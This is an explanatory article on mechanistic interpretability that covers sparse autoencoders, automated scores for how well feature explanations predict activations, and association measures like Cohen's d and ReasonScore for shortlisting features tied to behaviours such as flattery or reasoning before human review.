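# Using automated scores to choose which model features people review

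## What features are and why a score chooses them first

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Much of this research starts by splitting the network's internal activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or a bug in computer code. A person can judge a feature by reading the texts that activate it. But one network can yield millions of features, so researchers have a computer score them all and review only those with the best scores.

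### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, even though they seem like the natural thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The paper proposes that superposition is the reason. In superposition, a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons.

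A feature, in this line of work, is usually one such direction. Its activation is a number for how strongly it responds to a given token. To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two parts. Write **x** for the list of numbers at one token. The encoder computes the activation of each feature *i*:

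$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here the weights **w**ᵢ and the bias *b*ᵢ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and **b** is a fixed offset. Training has to make the copy accurate while keeping most features off. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of this quantity over many tokens:

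$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

The first term is the copying error. The second charges a price, set by λ, for every bit of activation.

For example, let **x** = (4, 2), and suppose three features have directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for each feature, and the decoder's offset is zero. Feature 1 gets 0.6×4 + 0.8×2 − 0.5 = 3.5. Feature 2 gets 0.8×4 − 0.6×2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Feature 3 gets −4.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so it is off. The decoder adds 3.5×(0.6, 0.8) to 1.5×(0.8, −0.6) to get (3.3, 1.9), so the squared error is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1×(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, for a total of 1.0.

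Real dictionaries are far larger and sparser. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature responds to that bridge in particular. Others among the top five respond to the word "bridge" in several languages and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Newer dictionaries keep the same two equations with small changes. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released for Google's Gemma 3 models, mostly replace ReLU with a version that zeroes everything below a learned threshold. They also penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

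These formulas reward accurate copies made from few parts. They don't measure whether a part corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so somebody has to check that afterwards. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts a model is supposed to represent. Most other authors use "feature" for both, which is convenient but slightly misleading.

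### Dashboards and explanations

A dashboard is a page that gathers the evidence on one feature. Bricken and colleagues published an early version that shows texts that activate the feature, the tokens it makes more or less likely as the model's next output, and how the model's predictions change when the feature is set to zero. Neuronpedia, a public website, now offers similar pages for many models. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked on automated explanations in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, describe how a researcher uses a dashboard. The researcher looks at the strongest activations and a sample of weaker ones, forms a hypothesis, and tests it on new sentences. The researcher then steers the feature, raising or lowering it inside the running model to see how the output changes.

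An explanation is a short description of what a feature responds to or does. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, a feature activates on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so "English idioms" would be a reasonable first attempt at an explanation. A person can write the explanation, but a language model, called the explainer, usually does. A second model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the feature activates. The explanation score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Simulation, detection and fuzzing are three ways to run this test.

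### More features than anyone can read

An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, and studies that inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred. If an expert needed three minutes per dashboard, reviewing the smallest dictionary in that range would take about 820 hours, or five months of full-time work, for one layer of one model. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Reviewing the other 12 million or so at the same rate would take one person nearly three centuries.

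Published hand ratings are correspondingly small. Raters for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) judged whether 150 features from one language model and 192 from another were interpretable, answering yes, no or maybe. Two raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) inspected 30 randomly chosen live features per SAE, and the paper warns that raters may be overconfident about a muddled feature or miss an abstract one that the dashboard does not bring out. Random samples like these are a good way to estimate how interpretable a dictionary is overall, but they are likely to miss the few features that matter for a particular purpose.

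Automated methods can interpret every feature in a model's dictionary, and the cost of doing so fell quickly. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. These estimates are now out of date because they use that month's prices, but they show when scoring a whole dictionary became affordable for a small research group.

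Later figures vary with the model and with how thorough the test is. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimate that writing a million explanations costs $200, while testing each one on 100 short texts with a Llama model costs around $6,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports higher prices per feature, but scoring again cost more than explaining. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 540 features cost about $5 to explain and $45 to score. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that runs its own experiments on a feature, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which would come to between $6,400 and $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. So even before people review anything, cost is a reason to give every feature a quick score and use slower methods only on a selection.

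### How the practice arose

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. OpenAI said when announcing the work that reading neurons by hand "doesn't scale well". Most explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

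Bricken and colleagues turned from neurons to SAE features that October. They used automated scores too, but wrote that they had no "metric we trust more than human judgment", so one author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged weak and strong activations separately, because the strongest examples often look cleaner than the rest and could mislead him. The work was slow, and he rated only 162 features and neurons in total, while the dictionary had 4,096 features.

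Within eight months, the dictionaries had grown too large for that approach. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect every feature in theirs, so they searched for features that were active on every prompt in a set about some topic and inactive on a contrasting set. They then inspected the results and steered the promising ones. EleutherAI released its open-source pipeline in July 2024, and Parkhamchuk and Payne describe its successor, Delphi, as the current standard for labelling SAE features. Ranking has since become part of the tools. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a program that opens with a table where users rank and filter features before choosing which to study in detail. Kim and colleagues complain that Neuronpedia's dashboards give little guidance on where to look.

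### The procedure

Details differ from study to study, but the work follows a common order:

1. Remove the dead features.
2. Score every feature that remains.
3. Rank the features by score.
4. Cut the ranking at some score or rank. The features above the cut-off form the shortlist.
5. Have people review each feature on the shortlist, using its dashboard.
6. Test the accepted features further, for instance by steering.

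*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a score to choose which features of an image recognition network to inspect. The study collects the 50 image patches that activate each feature most, ranks features by their mean activation on those patches, and inspects the top 100. It then picks features from this group that look different from one another and switches them off to see whether the network's predictions change. The score is crude because a high mean activation shows only that a feature responds strongly to something, and a person still has to find out what.

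Even the first step involves a choice, because whether a feature counts as dead depends on which texts researchers run. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one dictionary of 131,000 never activated on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the dictionary's training data. Researchers could easily discard a feature for a rare behaviour at this stage if their sample contains no instance of that behaviour.

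The choice of score matters more. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento), and measured how much each active feature contributed to the answer by switching it off. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious step in the reasoning, ranked 97th by activation, so anyone who reviewed only the ten most active features would have missed it. Another score, attribution, estimates the effect of switching a feature off without doing so, and eight of its top ten features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

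### Two questions for a score

Scores can help answer two different questions that are easily confused. Explanation scores address whether people can understand a feature at all. To find out whether the feature is related to a behaviour that somebody cares about, such as deception or flattery, researchers use an association score, which measures how much more the feature activates on texts that show the behaviour than on other texts.

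How well a feature can be explained is weak evidence of how interesting it is. OpenAI reported that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 could not explain many of the interesting ones. Some features also seem obscure only because the explainer examines the texts that activate them and not their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, although increasing its activation makes the model produce words related to reputation. A shortlist based only on explanation scores could well leave that feature out.

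Association can also mislead, because a feature that is strongly active on texts about lying may represent only the topic. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. Scores cannot distinguish between them, which is one reason people review the features afterward.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a shortlist is. Precision is the share of shortlisted features that meet the search's criterion, such as being understandable or being tied to flattery. Recall is the share of all features meeting that criterion that reached the shortlist.

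$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right features on the shortlist}}{\text{all features on the shortlist}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right features on the shortlist}}{\text{all right features in the dictionary}}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, and 80 of them follow the behaviour in question. A score shortlists 100 features, of which 60 are correct, so precision is 60% and recall is 75%. The reason to let a score choose first is that reviewers who opened 100 dashboards at random would find only about 0.5 correct features on average.

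Precision is easier to measure than recall. Reviewers see every feature on the shortlist, so precision can be calculated directly from their judgments, though any mistakes they make will affect it. Recall also depends on the right features that nobody reviewed. There are 20 of these in the example, but in a real dictionary the number would be unknown.

Researchers also use precision and recall to describe a single explanation, counting texts instead of features. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" matches every text where the feature activates but also many where it doesn't, so it has high recall and low precision. "Stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses the texts with "won't".

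The cut-off for a shortlist trades precision against recall. Moving it further down the ranking adds features without removing any, so recall rises or stays the same. But reviewers then have more features to check, and if the score is any good, the added features are less likely to be right than those already on the list, so precision falls.

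## Scoring how well a feature can be explained

Most explanation scores still follow the pattern that Bills and colleagues set in 2023, in which the scorer is given only the explanation and has to predict the activations. Later researchers mostly use tests that need less compute.

### The explain-then-score pipeline

Delphi, the open-source pipeline from Paulo and colleagues, runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens and lists how strongly the feature activates on each. An explainer model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, reads these passages and writes a short explanation. One feature activated on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer wrote that the feature responds to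 prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return.

The scorer then makes its predictions on new texts, without seeing the activations. The texts must be new because an explanation could otherwise fit a chance pattern in the 40 passages. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 inactive texts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range.

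The explainer and the scorer both affect a feature's score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared six explainers and found that average purity, a score defined below, rose from 0.35 with a very small Llama model to 0.73 with GPT-4o. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers also produce lower scores. A ranking therefore makes sense only if every feature in it went through the same explainer and scorer.

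### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original test. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here *a*ₜ is the real activation at token *t*, *â*ₜ is the prediction, bars mark averages, and the sums cover every token in every test text. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

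Detection asks for less. The scorer reads a whole text and answers yes or no: does the feature activate anywhere in it? The usual score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts answered yes}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts answered no}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and so does always answering yes. Plain accuracy can be misleading when the two groups differ in size. An early version of EleutherAI's test used 50 activating texts and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random activating text higher than a random inactive one. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

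Fuzzing is similar to detection, but it tests individual tokens. The program marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. One example in Delphi's instructions to the scorer has an explanation about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. Marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a text about line coaches is wrong. Fuzzing also uses balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5.

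Paulo and colleagues measured the chance level by giving the scorer random explanations. Their median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for real explanations. But a quarter of the random explanations scored at least 0.58 on detection, so a score of 0.6 for a single feature is weak evidence that its explanation is good.

The main argument against simulation is its cost, which Paulo and colleagues estimate is at least five times that of detection or fuzzing. The cheaper tests don't seem to be worse. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the texts, the rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

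The tests can still give the same feature very different scores. One feature, explained as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish a marked link from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which part of a link would activate the feature. Another feature responds to verbs in phrases like "is needed" and "is technically correct". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because its explanation described the tokens well and the surrounding texts poorly. Either feature could rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on another, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one.

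### One feature and ten texts

Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The explainer's explanation for this feature was "belt". The ten invented texts below show how detection would treat this explanation and two others, assuming the scorer applies each one literally.

| Text | Feature active? | "Belts" | "Sporting success under someone's belt" | "The idiom 'under someone's belt'" |
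|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three titles under her belt, she returned to the court | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The striker already has ten goals under his belt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Once you have a few chapters under your belt | yes | yes | no | yes |
| He went home with two whiskies under his belt | yes | yes | no | yes |
| She had a law degree under her belt at 22 | yes | yes | no | yes |
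| The council meets again on Tuesday | no | no | no | no |
| Stir in the flour and leave it to rest | no | no | no | no |
| Click the icon to reset your password | no | no | no | no |
| March was wetter than usual | no | no | no | no |
| The museum closes at five | no | no | no | no |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | **1.0** | **0.7** | **1.0** |

"Belts" is much too broad, but it scores as well as the correct explanation because none of the inactive texts mentions a belt. The sporting explanation is too narrow. It matches two of the five activating texts and none of the inactive ones, so it scores ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.7.

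If the five inactive texts are replaced with ones about a seat belt, a conveyor belt, a karate black belt, an asteroid belt and a belt buckle, "belts" wrongly accepts all five. Its score falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the correct explanation stays at 1.0. If instead the feature activates most strongly in match reports, and the test takes its activating texts only from the strongest activations, the sporting explanation would also score 1.0.

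### How the choice of texts shapes the score

Real features show the same effects. Paulo and colleagues had the explainer write two explanations of one feature. The first, based only on the strongest activations, described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. It scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The second was based on texts from the whole activation range, which also included words like "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. It covered these words as well and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

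Giving the explainer texts from the whole range of activations, instead of only the strongest, usually improves its explanations but can sometimes make them worse. One feature responds to food, often leftovers. Given only the strongest activations, the explainer identified this pattern, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. Given texts from the whole range, it produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. On average, though, explanations based on the strongest activations did worse on the rest of the range, which a test that used only the strongest activations would have missed.

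Inactive texts matter just as much. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features activate in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive text rarely contains the word in question. Testing on such texts can show that a feature relates to belts, but not which uses of the word activate it. EleutherAI suggested also testing explanations on near misses, which are texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature on up to 50 activating texts from across the range, 50 random inactive texts and up to 50 near misses, and reports the results for random texts and near misses separately.

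Near misses also help with explanations that fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had explained by hand and found only 235 different explanations. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features. If two features have the same explanation and activate on the same texts, detection must give them the same score, so a shortlist could fill with features that reviewers cannot tell apart by their explanations. McCann proposes a discrimination score that pairs a text activating only the feature under test with a text activating only a similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the first text higher. A feature explained as "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another feature with that explanation. McCann did not run this test with a language model, and it would take roughly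 32 times as much compute as detection.

The layout of the texts can be enough to find the right answers without using the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In 91% of the activating texts, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had done the scoring averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code. If the program had instead marked random tokens in the inactive texts, the same rule would still have reached 0.88.

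The scorers did not necessarily rely on the position of the marks, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on such texts is not enough to show that the scorer used the explanation. Shuffling the explanations between features is a simple check. When Chen did this with ordinary web text that began and ended at random points, one scorer's average simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so its score on that text clearly depended on the explanations.

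### FADE and purity

Puri and colleagues built FADE because one number cannot show what is wrong with an explanation. Their method produces four scores, and the one called purity turns detection around. A language model first judges whether each text expresses the concept in the explanation, and the program then ranks the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

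$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Precision, *p*ⱼ, is the share of the first *j* texts in the ranking that express the concept, and recall, *r*ⱼ, is the share of all concept texts found among them. Suppose five texts, strongest activation first, are judged yes, yes, no, yes, no. Recall rises by a third at the first, second and fourth texts, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. In a large sample, a random order would score about the share of texts that express the concept, so the chance level for purity changes with the sample, unlike the chance level for detection.

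Clarity and responsiveness measure how well the feature's activation separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't. Both use this formula:

$$G = |2P - 1|$$

where *P* is the probability that a random concept text activates the feature more strongly than a random other text. If activation is unrelated to the concept, *P* is 0.5 and the score is 0. Responsiveness uses natural texts. For clarity, a language model writes new concept texts from the explanation alone.

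The belt feature shows why this difference is useful. A model given only the explanation "belt" will write about all sorts of belts, and most of those texts won't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are still high, because the natural texts that strongly activate the feature do mention a belt. Anyone who looked only at purity would accept an explanation that leaves out the idiom. In another of FADE's examples, the explanation captures a feature's main meaning, but purity is low because the feature also responds strongly to unrelated things.

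Simulation scoring is known to favor broad explanations. Given "the word stop", an explanation from EleutherAI's example, a scorer could predict activity on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. Puri and colleagues found signs of this problem in a large set of explained neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% with the highest simulation scores, as someone making a shortlist might. This group had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and its purity was worse. They attribute this partly to the explainer, which its developers had trained on explanations with high simulation scores, so other explainers may do better.

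*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores themselves by checking whether a score falls when a correct concept is made too generic or too narrow. Before scoring a whole dictionary, a research team can run a small version of this check by hand, using a few features it already understands and some deliberately bad explanations of them.

### Scoring effects on the output

The scores so far test whether an explanation predicts when a feature activates. Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests whether it describes what the feature does to the model's output. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while the program steers the feature. The scorer then measures how likely the explanation is, given each continuation:

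$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Here *z* is the explanation, *p* is the probability that the scorer assigns to it, and 𝔼 is an average over prompts and continuations. If the explanation is four times as likely after the steered text as after the normal text, the score for that prompt is log 4, or about 1.4. A score of 0 means that steering made the explanation no more likely. Very strong steering can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to explain but reveals little about the feature, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions.

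FADE's fourth score, faithfulness, has a similar purpose. It measures the largest increase in concept-related output that steering can produce:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where *R*₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature set to zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any steering strength. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at zero and in 40% at best, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. In one dictionary of 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues found an average purity of 0.69 but an average faithfulness of only 0.17. The two numbers are on different scales, but it seems that many features with good explanations of their activations have little visible effect on what the model writes about.

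### Explanation scores and steering

If explanation scores also predicted which features are useful for steering, one ranking could serve both purposes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 90 SAEs from three language models. The study gave each SAE an explanation score, based on the same kind of yes-or-no prediction as detection, and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model rated whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

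The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear correlation among SAEs with several hundred.

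Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering performance and explanation scores dropped to roughly zero. Someone who wants features for steering is clearly better off measuring their effects directly.

Each data point in this study is a whole SAE, so the correlation cannot show whether the best-explained features within one dictionary steer better than the others. Some evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, who found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores among features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

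### Random baselines

Two groups have tested whether explanation scores fall when there is nothing interesting to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies of these models with random parameters. A random copy has learned little or nothing from text, so its features cannot reflect sophisticated computation. Yet in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. Scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

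The likely reason is that a random network still responds to a word fairly consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "trainers" or "tasks", which is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Single-word features also tended to score higher, though less so in trained networks. A shortlist based only on explanation scores will probably contain many single-word features.

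Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they started each feature's decoder direction at random and let it move only a little during training. Explanations for this SAE were right about 88% of the time on a detection test, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. The restricted SAE could still score well because its encoder was free to learn, and the test measures only when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. When they froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The inactive texts in both cases were random, so the test would also have failed to catch many explanations that were too broad.

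Defenders of the scores reply that they were built to test explanations and shouldn't be expected to prove that a feature matters. This seems right for individual features. "The word 'trainers'" is an excellent explanation of a feature that activates on "trainers", whether or not the network has learned anything, so a high score is correct. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises similar replies from Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results for random networks are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues also say that their results don't show that SAEs fail to learn anything meaningful from trained models.

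The reply is weaker when researchers use average scores to judge a whole SAE. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls explanation scores an indirect measure of how interpretable features are, because choices made while writing the explanations affect them. Paulo and colleagues suggest that average scores can still reveal a poor SAE, and they can catch at least a very bad one. In their tests, an SAE with random parameters had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. A dictionary full of real but trivial features is harder to detect this way. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a randomised model as well, which would show a research team how high such features can score before it decides which of its own to review.

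## Scoring how closely a feature follows a behaviour

Association scores are meant for finding features related to a behaviour, such as flattery. The resulting ranking depends on which texts the researchers compare and which formula they use. An explanation score can show that a feature responds to the word "trainers", but that doesn't help someone find features related to flattery.

### Two labelled sets of text

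Each text needs a label for whether it shows the behaviour. The label can come from a person, a rule or a language model, and wrong labels make the two sets of texts harder to tell apart. The researchers run the model on every text and record each feature's activations. A text has many tokens, so they reduce the feature's activations on it to one number. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest activation, which depends less on the text's length or how often a word recurs. Other studies average over all tokens, which favours features that stay active through a long passage.

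The choice of comparison texts matters at least as much as the scoring formula. If the flattering texts are replies to people who shared their poems and the comparison texts are weather reports, features for poetry will get high scores. Neutral replies about the same poems would be a much better comparison. Ma and colleagues see this problem in studies of reasoning, many of which compare step-by-step solutions with direct answers. These differ in wording and style as well as in reasoning.

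### Four measures on one feature

Suppose a feature's highest activations are 7, 5, 4, 4 and 0 on five flattering replies, and 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on five neutral replies.

The simplest measure is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, which here is 4 − 1 = 3. This measure depends on the feature's scale. If every activation were ten times as large, the difference would be 30, but the feature would separate the two sets no better.

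Cohen's *d* removes the scale by dividing the difference by the typical spread within the sets:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_B - \bar a_O}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_B-1)s_B^2 + (n_O-1)s_O^2}{n_B+n_O-2}}$$

Here *B* is the set of texts with the behaviour, *O* is the set of other texts, *n* is the number of texts, and *s*² with a subscript is the variance within a set. The variances are 6.5 and 1.5, so *s* is 2 and *d* is 3/2 = 1.5. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. The reasoning features that Ma and colleagues shortlisted in three language models had average *d* values between 0.60 and 1.02, so a *d* of 1.5 would be unusually high.

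ROC-AUC is the AUROC of the previous section, applied to activations. A flattering reply can be paired with a neutral one in 25 ways. The flattering reply has the higher activation in 20 of these pairs, and two other pairs tie at zero. Counting each tie as half a win gives an ROC-AUC of 21/25 = 0.84.

The activation frequency ratio ignores how strong the activations are and compares how often the feature is on:

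$$\text{ratio} = \frac{q_B + 0.01}{q_O + 0.01}$$

where *q* is the share of texts on which the feature exceeds a threshold. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero. Ma and colleagues set the threshold at half the standard deviation of the baseline activations, or at 0.01 if that is higher. In the example, taking the neutral replies as the baseline, it is about 0.6. Four of the five flattering replies and three of the five neutral ones exceed it, so the ratio is 0.81/0.61 = 1.33.

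That is a poor result for a feature that did well on the other measures, because the feature is on almost as often for neutral replies as for flattering ones, only more weakly. A rare feature can show the opposite pattern. Suppose a second feature has an activation of 2 on 30 of 100 flattering replies and is off on the other 70 and on all 100 neutral replies.

| Measure | Common feature | Rare feature |
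|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| ROC-AUC (ties count half) | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Activation frequency ratio | 1.33 | 31 |

Three measures rank the common feature first, but the rare one is active only when there is flattery. It may respond to one kind of flattery, such as praise for someone's intelligence, and a reviewer would probably want to see it.

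Ties matter a lot for such features because most of their activations are zero. The ROC-AUC formula that Ma and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so the rare feature would score 0.30, which looks worse than guessing. Anyone computing this measure for sparse features should check how the software treats ties.

Ma and colleagues repeated part of their study with ROC-AUC and the frequency ratio in place of Cohen's *d*, and the results barely changed. This is some evidence that the choice of measure matters little, but they also required every feature to have a *d* of at least 0.3 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6. A feature that is on for 10% of the reasoning texts and none of the others has a ROC-AUC of only 0.55, even with ties counted as half, so it would be excluded however high its frequency ratio was.

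### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, carried out the whole procedure, from an association score to human review and steering. They looked for the features behind reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a language model that writes out a long train of thought before it answers. They labelled individual tokens rather than whole texts, using a list of words that tend to appear when the model hesitates or changes direction.

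To make the list, they compared how often each word appears in DeepSeek-R1's solutions and in reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words with the largest differences, removed those that are common in books, and chose the ones they thought best captured reasoning. The final ten were "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but", although it is common in books, because earlier research links it to reasoning. They counted "but" and "another" only when they began with a capital letter.

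The words do seem to affect the model's performance. When Galichin and colleagues prevented it from writing any of them, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6% on average.

A feature involved in reasoning might activate just before or after one of these words, so the score uses a window from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. Let μ be a feature's average activation, either inside all such windows or outside them. For feature *i*,

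$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{in}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{in}}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{out}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{out}}}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of the activation of all features. The score is therefore a difference in mean activation, adjusted for how active the whole dictionary is in each place. The factor *H* is an entropy penalty, which lowers the score of features that respond to only a few of the ten words:

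$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

*p*ᵢ(*r*) is the feature's average activation near word *r* divided by the sum of these averages over all ten words. *H* is 1 if the feature activates equally near all ten words and 0 if it activates near only one. The exponent α sets how severe the penalty is.

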